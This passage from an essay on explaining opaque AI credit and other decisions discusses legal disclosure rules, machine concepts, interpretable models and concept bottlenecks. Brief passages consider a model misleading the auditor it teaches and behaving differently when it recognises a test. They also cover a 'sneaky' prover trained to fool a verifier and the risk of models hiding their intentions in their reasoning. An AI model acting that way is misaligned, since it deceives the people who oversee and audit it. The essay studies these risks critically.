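The counterfactual may also be bad advice because it assumes *u* would stay the same. If Marta got a pay rise, her account would show larger deposits and probably different spending, so *u* would change too. If *u* fell to 0.53, she would score 34 + 10 + 53 = 97 and the bank would refuse her again.

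The full formula includes every weight in the network. With that and Marta's data, an expert could confirm that she scored 96 and see how *u* responds to changes in her transactions. This is roughly what the Austrian court's expert wanted for CK. But even with this information, an expert might not know whether *u* measures anything a bank should consider.

For the fourth answer, suppose the bank tests the model on 2,000 past borrowers, 1,000 from each of two ethnic groups. In each group, 900 people repaid and 100 defaulted. The model would have refused these numbers of them:

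| | Refused, though they repaid | Refused, and they defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 90 of 900 | 70 of 100 |
| Second group | 180 of 900 | 80 of 100 |

The model is right about 1,680 of the 2,000 people, or 84 per cent, while lending to everybody would have been right 90 per cent of the time. The bank may still prefer the model, because a default costs it much more than a lost customer. But of the 420 people the model would refuse, 270 would have repaid. It would also refuse good borrowers in the second group twice as often as in the first. Marta can't tell from these figures whether the model was wrong about her.

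Wachter and Mittelstadt have proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", which Felzmann and colleagues discuss. Before making a decision, companies would have to justify their need for certain data and show that their methods are accurate and statistically reliable. Under such a right, test results like these would be a large part of what the bank would have to give Marta.

Unequal error rates now carry less legal weight in the United States. Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, whatever the lender intended. The CFPB removed this test in April 2026, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). A neutral-looking criterion now breaks the rule only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy,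 intending to treat protected groups differently.

That test works poorly for a nameless feature, because *u* could closely track race without anyone intending or noticing it. The problem also arises with named features. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending.

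The change took effect on 21 July 2026. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that it doesn't affect state laws or the Fair Housing Act, which covers loans secured on homes. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule in federal court.

The bank could also admit in writing that most of Marta's score came from a pattern in her account that its model measures but its staff can't describe. That might satisfy Article 86, since it identifies the main element of the decision, but she couldn't do much with it. Under the 2022 circular, the same admission would have been a reason for the bank to stop using the model.

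### Whether people get an easier ride

A human loan officer might not explain himself any better. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that we often hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. Like Esposito, they point out that we don't ask what an official's neurons did. We accept his explanation if he tells us what he believed and what he was trying to do, even though he may be unaware of his own biases. Similarly, doctors prescribe some medicines without anyone knowing how they work. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of AI should be of the everyday kind we accept from officials.

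This does little to help Marta's bank, though it is a good reply to anyone who demands an account of every weight in a network. A loan officer who told her that something about her account bothered him, but couldn't say what, would also fail to meet Regulation B. The official interpretation requires human decision-makers to give the factors they actually reviewed. An equal standard would still require reasons in everyday terms, and the bank has none for *u*.

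Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues in 2022 that a double standard is sometimes justified. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should have to be more transparent than people, and apply their argument to automated transport, among other things.

The credit example also gives some support to a double standard. When an officer gives low income as his reason, we can guess how he would treat similar applicants, because he shares our concepts and makes familiar mistakes. We can't make that guess when a model's reason is *u*. A model's quirks can also affect more people, since a bank may apply the same model to every applicant in the country, while an officer sees only his own customers. Models are also easier to examine. A regulator could run Marta's application through the model a thousand times with small changes, but the same test wouldn't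 work on a loan officer because he would remember his earlier answers.

### Explanation in place of access

Madalina Busuioc, Deirdre Curtin and Marco Almada think the emphasis on explanation has done damage. In their view, transparency originally meant that outsiders could see documents and data for themselves. In debates about AI, it has come to mean that a system's owner tells them about it. The owner chooses what to reveal, and often nobody outside can check whether it is true. Tools like LIME, which explain a model through a simpler one, suit owners because the original can stay secret.

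One example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and they wrongly accused many families, some of whom went bankrupt or lost their children to foster care. When people tried to challenge the system, they were told that officials couldn't see the algorithm's inputs either. Some officials reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so".

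Busuioc and her co-authors examined a draft of the AI Act and found the same preference for explanation over access. Providers could meet Article 13 with statistics about a system's outputs, and the public database of high-risk systems would contain mostly information that providers had selected. The draft gave individuals no right to information about a system. Article 86 of the final Act gives them a right to hear the deployer's account, which does little to address this criticism.

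Other researchers doubt that access would achieve much, because few people can read source code and even experts may learn little from it. They also object that tax cheats could exploit it. Busuioc and her co-authors reply that journalists, academics and regulators can warn the public about problems, as some have already done by painstakingly reconstructing secret models from the outside.

On cheating, they cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that attempts to game a well-designed system have good results. Someone who games her credit score by paying off her overdraft has become a better borrower. That defence doesn't obviously work for *u*. If applicants discovered that they could raise *u* by paying their rent on Thursdays, the bank wouldn't know whether they had become more reliable or were just gaming the network.

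Public access would still have helped Marta. Outsiders with the model and suitable test data could have shown that "irregular spending" was wrong for one account in five, and that the model refused good borrowers in one group twice as often. US regulators have recently cut back a related kind of disclosure. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* (2026) reports that the CFPB has dropped refusal reasons from the data lenders must report on small-business loans. But even with full access to the model, a journalist would at first be no better able than the bank's staff to say what *u* measures.

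## Teaching people the machine's concepts

Marta's bank tried to match *u* to a phrase its staff already knew. The staff could instead give the pattern its own name and learn to recognise it from examples, as medical students learn to recognise a heart murmur. Hewitt and colleagues recommend something similar for AI in general. They call the new names neologisms and want them to help people learn a machine's concepts and machines learn ours.

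### The case for new words

They assume, without trying to prove it, that people and machines divide up the world differently. If so, understanding a machine and controlling it are both problems of communication. People have to find out which distinctions the machine makes and teach it their own.

She also has to choose how much detail to include. A full record of a network's arithmetic is exact, but nobody can use it. "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is easy to understand but too vague to predict a move. Ordinary words tend to fall between the two, because people stop using words that are too narrow to reuse or too broad to be informative. Hewitt and his co-authors think that researchers looking for new words would be drawn towards the same middle level. Words can also be combined, so anyone who knows "house" and "boat" can make sense of "houseboat",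 but nobody could combine two descriptions of several pages each in that way.

A new name also discourages people from assuming they already know what a pattern means. OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and his co-authors would label its concept sentiment_M, with an M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from ours. A similar label might have reminded Marta's bank, before it wrote "irregular spending" in her letter, that the machine's concept could differ from the human one.

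Hewitt and his co-authors argue that the gap won't close without new words, even if each generation of models handles human concepts better than the last. They point out that a meaningless word in a prompt can still change a model's response drastically. They also expect the gap to widen as machines surpass us, because machines will do things we don't yet know how to do. But a machine can surpass us without having a concept we lack, as a pocket calculator does at multiplication.

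Hewitt and his co-authors answer the objection that existing words can describe anything by saying that the descriptions would be too long to use. They also doubt that anyone could map every feature and circuit in a large model, as others hope to do. They point out that biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, and still don't understand it. The worm example is a good argument against relying on a map, but it doesn't show that new words would work better.

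### How to train a word

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. Hewitt and his co-authors add a word to this table:

1. They create a new entry and fill it with random numbers or a copy of an existing word's embedding.
2. They write prompts that contain the new word. For each prompt they supply one reply that shows the concept and another that doesn't.
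3. They adjust the new word's embedding, and nothing else, to make the model more likely to give the first reply and less likely to give the second.

The model's own weights stay fixed, so anyone who leaves the new word out of a prompt gets exactly the original model.

They tried this on Gemma, a Google model, first with two human concepts. When they asked it to ensure that a reply had 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000, none of its replies to the test questions was the right length. When they replaced "ensure" with a trained word, many more replies were the right length.

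The second concept was variety. When asked to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7. After 100 guesses, it had about a 20 per cent chance of having matched a number picked at random. Random guessing would have a 69 per cent chance after ten guesses. A word trained to mean "different from the previous answer" made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

Only the third experiment tried to convey a machine's concept to humans. The researchers had Gemma write several replies to each question and score them itself, then trained a word on the difference between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused to give a recipe, and refusals were often the replies it scored lowest. Across 50 replies of each kind, Gemma gave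 the "good" replies an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" replies 3.2.

This lesson is modest, and the researchers could state it in ordinary English. They had also chosen the contrast themselves by asking Gemma for scores. To learn a concept nobody had thought of, they would first need a way to find examples of it.

### What "lack" means to a machine

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, and asked the model, Gemma, to explain them. On average, using the word moved Gemma 92 per cent of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples.

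They then asked Gemma what each word meant. It had seen only examples, never a definition, yet it described responses of the "wrong" kind as lacking "complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check each description, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. Long descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, produced 83 per cent of the desired change in behaviour on average. The first synonym Gemma gave produced only 25 per cent.

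In an informal trial, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. English speakers wouldn't expect "lack" to mean "be brief", so the researchers call it a machine-only synonym.

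Some of the strangeness probably comes from the method. The researchers started their word for short answers from the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact" and "precise". They started the word for wrong answers from "single", and got "small" and "tiny". These synonyms may be traces of the starting words, but they still affected the model. Asking for a "tiny" answer moved Gemma about a quarter of the way towards giving wrong answers.

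This adds to the worry about translating activations into text, where "eight legs" might stand for a ratio between two spacings. "Lack" is an ordinary word, but it affects a model in a way no reader would expect. It also passes the researchers' test, because the test measures how a description affects a model, not what a person would learn from it. The concept behind "lack" was familiar, though, and the researchers noticed the effect by counting sentences.

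Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a machine's own concept with a new word for replies to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference reply. A person can't easily spot such replies by reading them. Gemma produced them 67 per cent of the time when asked with the new word, compared with 28 per cent when the researchers put examples in the prompt instead. But Gemma produced them 72 per cent of the time when asked with the word trained for short answers, so much of the new word's effect may have come from making replies shorter. Hewitt and colleagues argue that brevity can't explain all of the effect, because only 4 per cent of replies were short when they asked for probable answers with plenty of numbers. However, only 24 per cent of the replies to that request were probable ones.

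People can currently use these new words in prompts, but the researchers don't let the model write them. A shared language would require both people and the model to be able to write them.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Chess players often learn patterns without words, by solving a set of puzzles on one theme. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used puzzles to teach people concepts taken from AlphaZero, a chess-playing machine.

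AlphaZero chooses its moves with a network and a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search plays out possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation that the search rated best and several that it rated lower. They then looked for a direction, *v*, along which the network's activations scored at least as high in the better line as in the worse one, at every step *t*:

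*v·a*ₜ(better) ≥ *v·a*ₜ(worse)

For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many directions can pass such a test, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values. This makes most entries zero and helps exclude irrelevant information. The method did not require anyone to specify in advance what the plan was about.

Most directions found in this way are useless or already familiar to chess players, so the researchers filtered them:

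- **Late learning.** They looked only at positions where AlphaZero disagreed about the best move with a slightly weaker version of itself, in the hope of finding ideas it had learned late in training.
- **Teachability.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. To keep a concept, they wanted these lessons to help more than lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
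- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match. This removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left.

Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teachability test, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the test for novelty.

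The researchers had another reason to think that AlphaZero's games contain something new. In one late layer, the network's representations of positions from its own games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from human games, although the positions themselves were no more varied. This shows that people play differently from AlphaZero, but they may still be able to understand its play, since a grandmaster may understand a plan and never choose it.

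Four grandmasters then took part in three stages. Each first solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, which several moves later lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards.

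| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published paper lists a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which doesn't fit its count of 7 out of 15. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives a final score of 44 per cent, which would be 7 out of 16.

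### What the grandmasters learned

Together the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance could shift the average) of 0.12. The usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32 for that pattern of gains and losses, so the improvement is less certain than the reported error suggests. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

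The main doubt is about what the lessons taught, and testing more players wouldn't remove it. Schut and her co-authors compared their machine students with others that had trained on random positions, but they had no such comparison for people. A grandmaster who had just seen a dozen surprising moves might simply have started looking for more of them. The researchers accept that this could explain part of the gain, though they think it less likely with players who look for such moves all the time. To find out, they could give half the players lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games and then set everyone the same final test.

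The scores also measure understanding imperfectly, because only AlphaZero's own move counted as correct. Schut and colleagues noticed that players often mentioned this move in their notes on the final test but chose a different one, perhaps out of habit. One player found AlphaZero's move before any lesson but missed finer points of the plan behind it.

We can't tell from the study what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded those that another network couldn't learn quickly. The study does provide some evidence that people can pick up an unfamiliar machine concept from a handful of examples, but it didn't produce a readable account of the concepts. Schut and her co-authors describe the one behind the bishop puzzle only loosely, and admit that it may not be clear what its examples have in common.

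Marta's bank could teach *u* to its staff in the same way. Suppose a loan officer studies 200 accounts with their values of *u*. She then looks at 100 new pairs and picks the account with the higher *u* in 90 of them, where guessing would get about 50. She has learned something close to the model's distinction, but like the experienced spider collector, she may be unable to describe it. If privacy rules allowed it, she could show Marta accounts that scored well and badly, but she couldn't give Marta a reason.

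### Asking the machine to teach

A good teacher finds out what the pupil has misunderstood and changes the lesson. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that language models should do this for people who want to understand them. Over a long conversation, the model would work out what the user knows and use that to help her understand the model better. If she said she knew nothing about gravitational waves, for instance, the model would take that into account in later explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer to a companion paper by Ayonrinde (2025) on ways to teach people machine concepts.

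A conversation would suit a concept like *u*, which the loan officer half understands. She could ask about the pairs she got wrong, or invent an account and ask how the model would score it. But each question depends on the previous answer, so two auditors may learn different things from the same model. With five possible questions in each round, ten rounds can go nearly ten million ways. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that this variation makes such explanations hard to reproduce or compare, and that the model's fluent reasons may still not match its calculations.

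The method also depends on a cooperative teacher. A model that can infer what a user believes can use this to correct her mistakes, but also to find a false explanation she will accept. This is a minor concern for someone learning chess from a machine that has no reason to mislead her, but a serious one for an auditor checking whether a model is deceiving people, because she would be relying on that same model to teach her.

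An auditor can protect herself against made-up explanations by asking for behaviour instead. Schut and her co-authors suggest that players could try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it responds. The response would be a move that AlphaZero actually plays, not a reason it could have made up. An auditor could likewise use what the model has taught her to predict its answers to new questions that she chooses. If her predictions fail, the lesson was wrong or incomplete. Correct predictions would tell her something about the model on questions of that kind, though a model that recognised the test might behave differently elsewhere.

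### Using a pattern without translating it

Researchers can still study a concept even if nobody can learn it. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers can give a pattern a code name and leave its meaning open, as long as they can find it again and change it with predictable results. Similarly, biologists have found rhythm, tempo and ornamentation in sperm whales' calls, but they don't know what much of it is for.

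Suppose an auditor finds such a pattern in a lending model and calls it X-17. She strengthens it while the model processes 1,000 old applications, and the model approves 480 of them instead of 600. Any disturbance of that strength might have lowered approvals, so as a matched control she adds random patterns of the same strength while the model processes the same applications. If approvals stay between 585 and 600, X-17 has an effect of its own. If they fall to about 480 again, she has learned only that disturbing the model this much lowers approvals.

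Pierucci and his co-authors add that setting a pattern to zero doesn't necessarily remove it, so the auditor has to justify whatever value she treats as "absent". They also say she should look for patterns in one set of data and test them in another. If she tried 1,000 useless patterns and accepted any result that chance would produce one time in 20, she would find about 50 apparent effects.

To weigh her results, she could use a Bayes factor:

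Bayes factor = (probability of the results if X-17 has its own effect)/(probability of the results if it doesn't)

A factor of 20 means the results are 20 times as likely if X-17 has its own effect as they are if it doesn't. It doesn't measure the size of the effect or identify what X-17 represents.

She could also describe X-17 by its position among other patterns. For example, it might be close to the pattern for late rent and far from the one for income, which would give her somewhere to look for a meaning.

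Pierucci and his co-authors have described how to look for concepts that nobody can translate, but they haven't found one. All their examples, including the "echoid" that affects spelling, are hypothetical.

An auditor who had done all this could report how much X-17 changes lending decisions on the kinds of application she tested. She could find out whether it is stronger in one ethnic group than another. She could also ask the bank to run the model without X-17 and see how many more defaults the model misses. The code name would be less misleading than "irregular spending", because nobody would mistake it for an explanation.

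She couldn't say that X-17 is beyond human understanding, since it might turn out next year to be something as ordinary as shopping late at night. She also couldn't say whether a bank should consider it, or whether it would have the same effect on applications unlike the ones she tested. If X-17 doubled after a software update, she could tell the bank to stop using the model until someone had investigated, but she wouldn't know what had gone wrong.

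## Holding the machine to human concepts

Developers can build a machine to use only human concepts, instead of teaching people the machine's concepts. If the bank's model could decide only through concepts that people already have, an auditor wouldn't need a code name like X-17.

### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that are interpretable from the start because their form is restricted, for example to a short list of rules or a sum of a few points. She doesn't think a separate explanation of an opaque model is a good substitute. If the explanation matched the model in every case, we could use it instead of the model. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong for one person in ten, who may have no way of finding out.

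One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. She compares it, with its more than 130 facts about each person, to three rules that an algorithm found in data from a Florida county. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, and they leave less room for clerical errors. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, a form with 130 entries has a 73 per cent chance of at least one mistake.

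The algorithm looks for the list of rules that makes this total as small as possible:

(share of people it misclassifies) + *λ* × (number of rules)

If *λ* is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem, and Rudin accepts that readable models often take more work and expertise to build.

She suspects that good readable models exist in many fields because the data rarely show that one model is best. The models with close to the best accuracy form what she calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This is plausible for predicting arrests or defaults, where luck plays a large part and many models do about equally well, but less so for chess, where AlphaZero can generate as many games as it needs and a slightly worse move can lose the game.

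### The asthma rule

The standard example of a readable model exposing an error comes from American pneumonia research in the mid-1990s. Caruana, Lou and colleagues retold it in 2015 in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted this best. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a network tested on one dataset assigned the higher risk to the patient who died 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum.

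Another method produced rules that people could read. According to one of them, asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that kept them alive.

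The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected it, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and so looked safe to send home. They chose logistic regression for use on patients, though it was less accurate. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

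Caruana and colleagues later built a more accurate readable model, which adds up a separate risk score for each of 46 facts about a patient and for ten pairs of facts. A doctor can view each score as a graph and delete or redraw it. On a second pneumonia dataset, where neural networks had beaten logistic regression by only about two percentage points, this model closed most of the gap. It again scored asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause but said that someone would have to investigate.

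The asthma rule stood out because the data had a column for asthma and doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous. If a readable model had scored patients on something like *u*, the pattern that Marta's bank couldn't describe, doctors wouldn't have known whether its graph should slope up or down.

### Putting named concepts in the middle

Hospital records come with named columns, but an X-ray is only a grid of pixels. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the model in two to deal with this:

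prediction = *f*(*g*(*x*))

The first part, *g*, turns the image *x* into scores for a list of concepts that people have chosen. The second part, *f*, takes only those scores as input. Developers need training images that someone has labeled with these concepts, but the finished model predicts the concepts in new images without such labels.

Suppose a model grades arthritis in a knee from 0 to 3, using three concepts that also run from 0 to 3:

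severity = 0.5 × (narrowing of the joint) + 0.4 × (bone spurs) + 0.1 × (calcification)

For one X-ray, *g* gives narrowing a 2, bone spurs a 3 and calcification a 0, so the severity is 1.0 + 1.2 + 0 = 2.2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes that score to 0, which lowers the severity to 1.0. She has corrected the model's output without knowing anything about its weights, and can see that the spur had added 1.2.

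Koh and colleagues tested the design on about 36,000 knee X-rays, using ten concepts. Its typical error was about 0.42 of a grade, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.44. When they replaced two of the model's concept scores with radiologists' readings, the error fell to about 0.3.

Their *f* was itself a small neural network, so a radiologist could change the concepts but couldn't read off the weights as in the example. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, say that this second step usually either stays opaque or loses accuracy when simplified. They replace it with a set of small decision trees that can also indicate which concepts are most worth a person's time to check.

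Later tests of correction can make a model look better than it is. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a text description of the image as the bottleneck. Adding one concept to the description raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the kinds of image the model most often got wrong. But the researchers took that concept from the correct class, which gave the model a strong hint. A person who didn't already know the answer might choose a less helpful concept.

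### Missing concepts and leaks

A bottleneck model can't use anything missing from its list of concepts. If Marta's bank built one with scores for income, past repayments and regular spending, the model would lose whatever else *u* had captured. The bank could add a side channel, which lets the second part of the model also use the raw transactions. That could restore the accuracy, but the side channel might carry information about spending too, so a clerk who corrected the spending score could no longer be sure she had corrected all the spending information the model used.

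Information can also leak through the scores. Suppose the bank trains both parts together, and staff read any spending score above 0.5 as "regular". The first part might learn to give 0.9 to regular spenders with a high *u* and 0.7 to regular spenders with a low one. Staff would see "regular" in both cases, but the second part could distinguish the two groups and so use *u* again under that label.

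If a clerk then checked the statements and changed 0.7 to 1, she would erase the hidden information, and the prediction might get worse. Koh and his colleagues saw something like this in a version of the knee model trained to prioritize grades far above concepts. Replacing its concept scores with the true ones slightly increased its error. They attributed this to scores that didn't match the real concepts well. That problem is broader than leakage, but it also means that correcting the scores can make the prediction worse.

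If the second part is trained separately, on concept values that people supplied, it can't learn such a code. On a test with 200 species of bird and 112 concepts such as wing colour, a model trained this way got 24 per cent of photographs wrong. Training the parts together cut the error to 20 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. We can't tell whether the four-point improvement came from leakage or from harmless adjustments. The jointly trained model also predicted the concepts slightly better, so checking those predictions wouldn't settle the question.

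### A test for an incomplete list

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect that a concept is missing before anyone knows what it is. Its example is someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by his distances to the North and South Poles. He expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but when he dives into the ocean, both shrink. Depth, a concept he lacks, has disrupted the relationship he expected between the two concepts he uses.

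To look for this in a model, the researchers compare two named concepts with each pattern that a sparse autoencoder finds. They measure similarity from −1 to 1. If *A* and *B* are the named concepts and *P* is the pattern, the three are frustrated when these two numbers have opposite signs:

similarity(*A*, *B*) and similarity(*A*, *P*) × similarity(*B*, *P*)

If the two distances have a similarity of −0.8 and each has a similarity of −0.5 to depth, the second number is +0.25. The signs conflict, and the size of the conflict is 0.25. For each pair of concepts, the researchers take the pattern with the largest conflict. They give most weight to directions that would change an unrestricted model's answer in borderline cases, because they couldn't see the problem using ordinary similarity.

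On 600 artificial datasets, bottleneck models were less accurate when the missing concept conflicted with the named ones than when it reinforced them. Unrestricted models did about equally well in both cases, so the conflict hadn't made the task itself harder.

Parisini and colleagues also tried two real tasks. One was spotting sarcastic headlines from positive and negative sentiment, with the strength of the sentiment as the missing concept. The other was telling gulls from terns. In both, frustration was higher when they left out the third concept than when they included it, with a *p*-value of 0.0488. That is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it comes from ten comparisons per task that reused much of the same training data. The researchers had also picked concepts they knew to be in conflict, so they have not yet shown that the test can find a gap nobody knew about.

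Even a reliable version would miss some gaps. If *u* were unrelated to income or repayments, leaving it out wouldn't change the relationship between them, however much it helped to predict defaults.

### Training for answers people can check

Nobody has a list of concepts for everything a language model does. Developers can instead restrict what it writes, by rewarding answers that a weaker checker can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school maths problems:

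1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They told a much larger model, the prover, to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". They rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky one for incorrect solutions that did.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training examples and repeated the process.

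They compared this with rewarding correct answers alone, which produced the most accurate model. But that model's solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds to check each one became less accurate and took longer. The helpful prover's accuracy also improved, and its solutions stayed as easy to check as they had been at the start, but it remained less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this gap in accuracy a "legibility tax".

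Training worked with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable with a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have helped, and they tested only one fairly easy set of problems with known answers. The method also produced a model that was good at writing convincing wrong solutions. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people got worse at spotting its mistakes as training went on.

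A legible solution lets someone check the answer even if the machine reached it another way. The prover could add numbers on a dial and still write out the method that schools teach. A reader could use that method to check the sum, but Marta can't check a prediction that she will default by reading an argument for it. Kirchner and his colleagues suggest letting one model reason freely and having a second write up the result, which might reduce the accuracy lost by training for legibility. It would also avoid pressure on the chain of thought, since they warn that such pressure could encourage a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI's policy of not grading its models' reasoning reflects a similar concern.

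### When the restriction is cheap

The loss in accuracy is smallest when the data already consist of facts that are meaningful to people. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build an opaque model to predict defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered a readable model instead and won a prize, and she reports that readable models did as well as opaque ones. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most one per cent. Being able to read the results helped the team find mistakes in the data and improve performance much more.

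Knee arthritis is another favourable case, because radiologists use the same concepts to decide the grade. In the bird test, having to use concepts such as wing colour reduced the models' accuracy more, but it also made it harder for them to rely on the background. When Koh and his colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and switched the backgrounds for the test, the ordinary network got 63 per cent wrong and the bottleneck models 48 to 50 per cent.

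*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) goes further, calling the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". It reports language models that meet its conditions for interpretability and match equivalent opaque models. One condition is that the model and its user agree on what each concept means, which requires the user to have the concept.

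Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* reports Zachary Lipton's objection that people use machine learning partly to take account of more features than anyone could consciously consider. Rudin replies to this kind of argument that a readable model might find the same hidden pattern. It might, if someone can express the pattern readably, but the staff at Marta's bank have tried and failed to do that for *u*.

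### Whether the restricted model would survive

Some customers prefer a readable model to a more accurate one. Nautilus describes an insurance company that turned down a neural network from IBM in favour of a less accurate set of rules, because its staff could relate to the rules. The pneumonia researchers made a similar choice. But COMPAS stayed in use even though three free rules were about as accurate. Rudin points out that a company can charge for a secret model but has no obvious way to make money from three rules anyone can copy.

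Competition makes it harder for a bank to keep using a readable model when an opaque one predicts better. Suppose two equally large groups of borrowers look identical in every named concept, but 2 per cent of one group will default and 10 per cent of the other. A bank with a readable model sees only the average risk of 6 per cent. If a default loses the whole of a €10,000 loan, the bank has to charge each borrower €600 to cover its losses. A rival that uses *u* can tell the groups apart and offer the safer one the same loan for €200. The safer borrowers leave, and the first bank is left with borrowers who cost it an average of €1,000 each. It would have to raise its price, adopt *u* or stop lending to them.

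A rule that bound every lender would remove that pressure. Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well. That ban would cover COMPAS but not the rival bank's model, which performs better than a readable one. Her weaker proposal may be more useful here. It would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Marta's bank would have caught 150 of the 200 defaults in its test. If the best readable model caught 140 while refusing no more good borrowers, a regulator could decide whether giving everyone a true reason was worth ten more defaults in 2,000 loans.

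## Judging an opaque artefact by tests and track record

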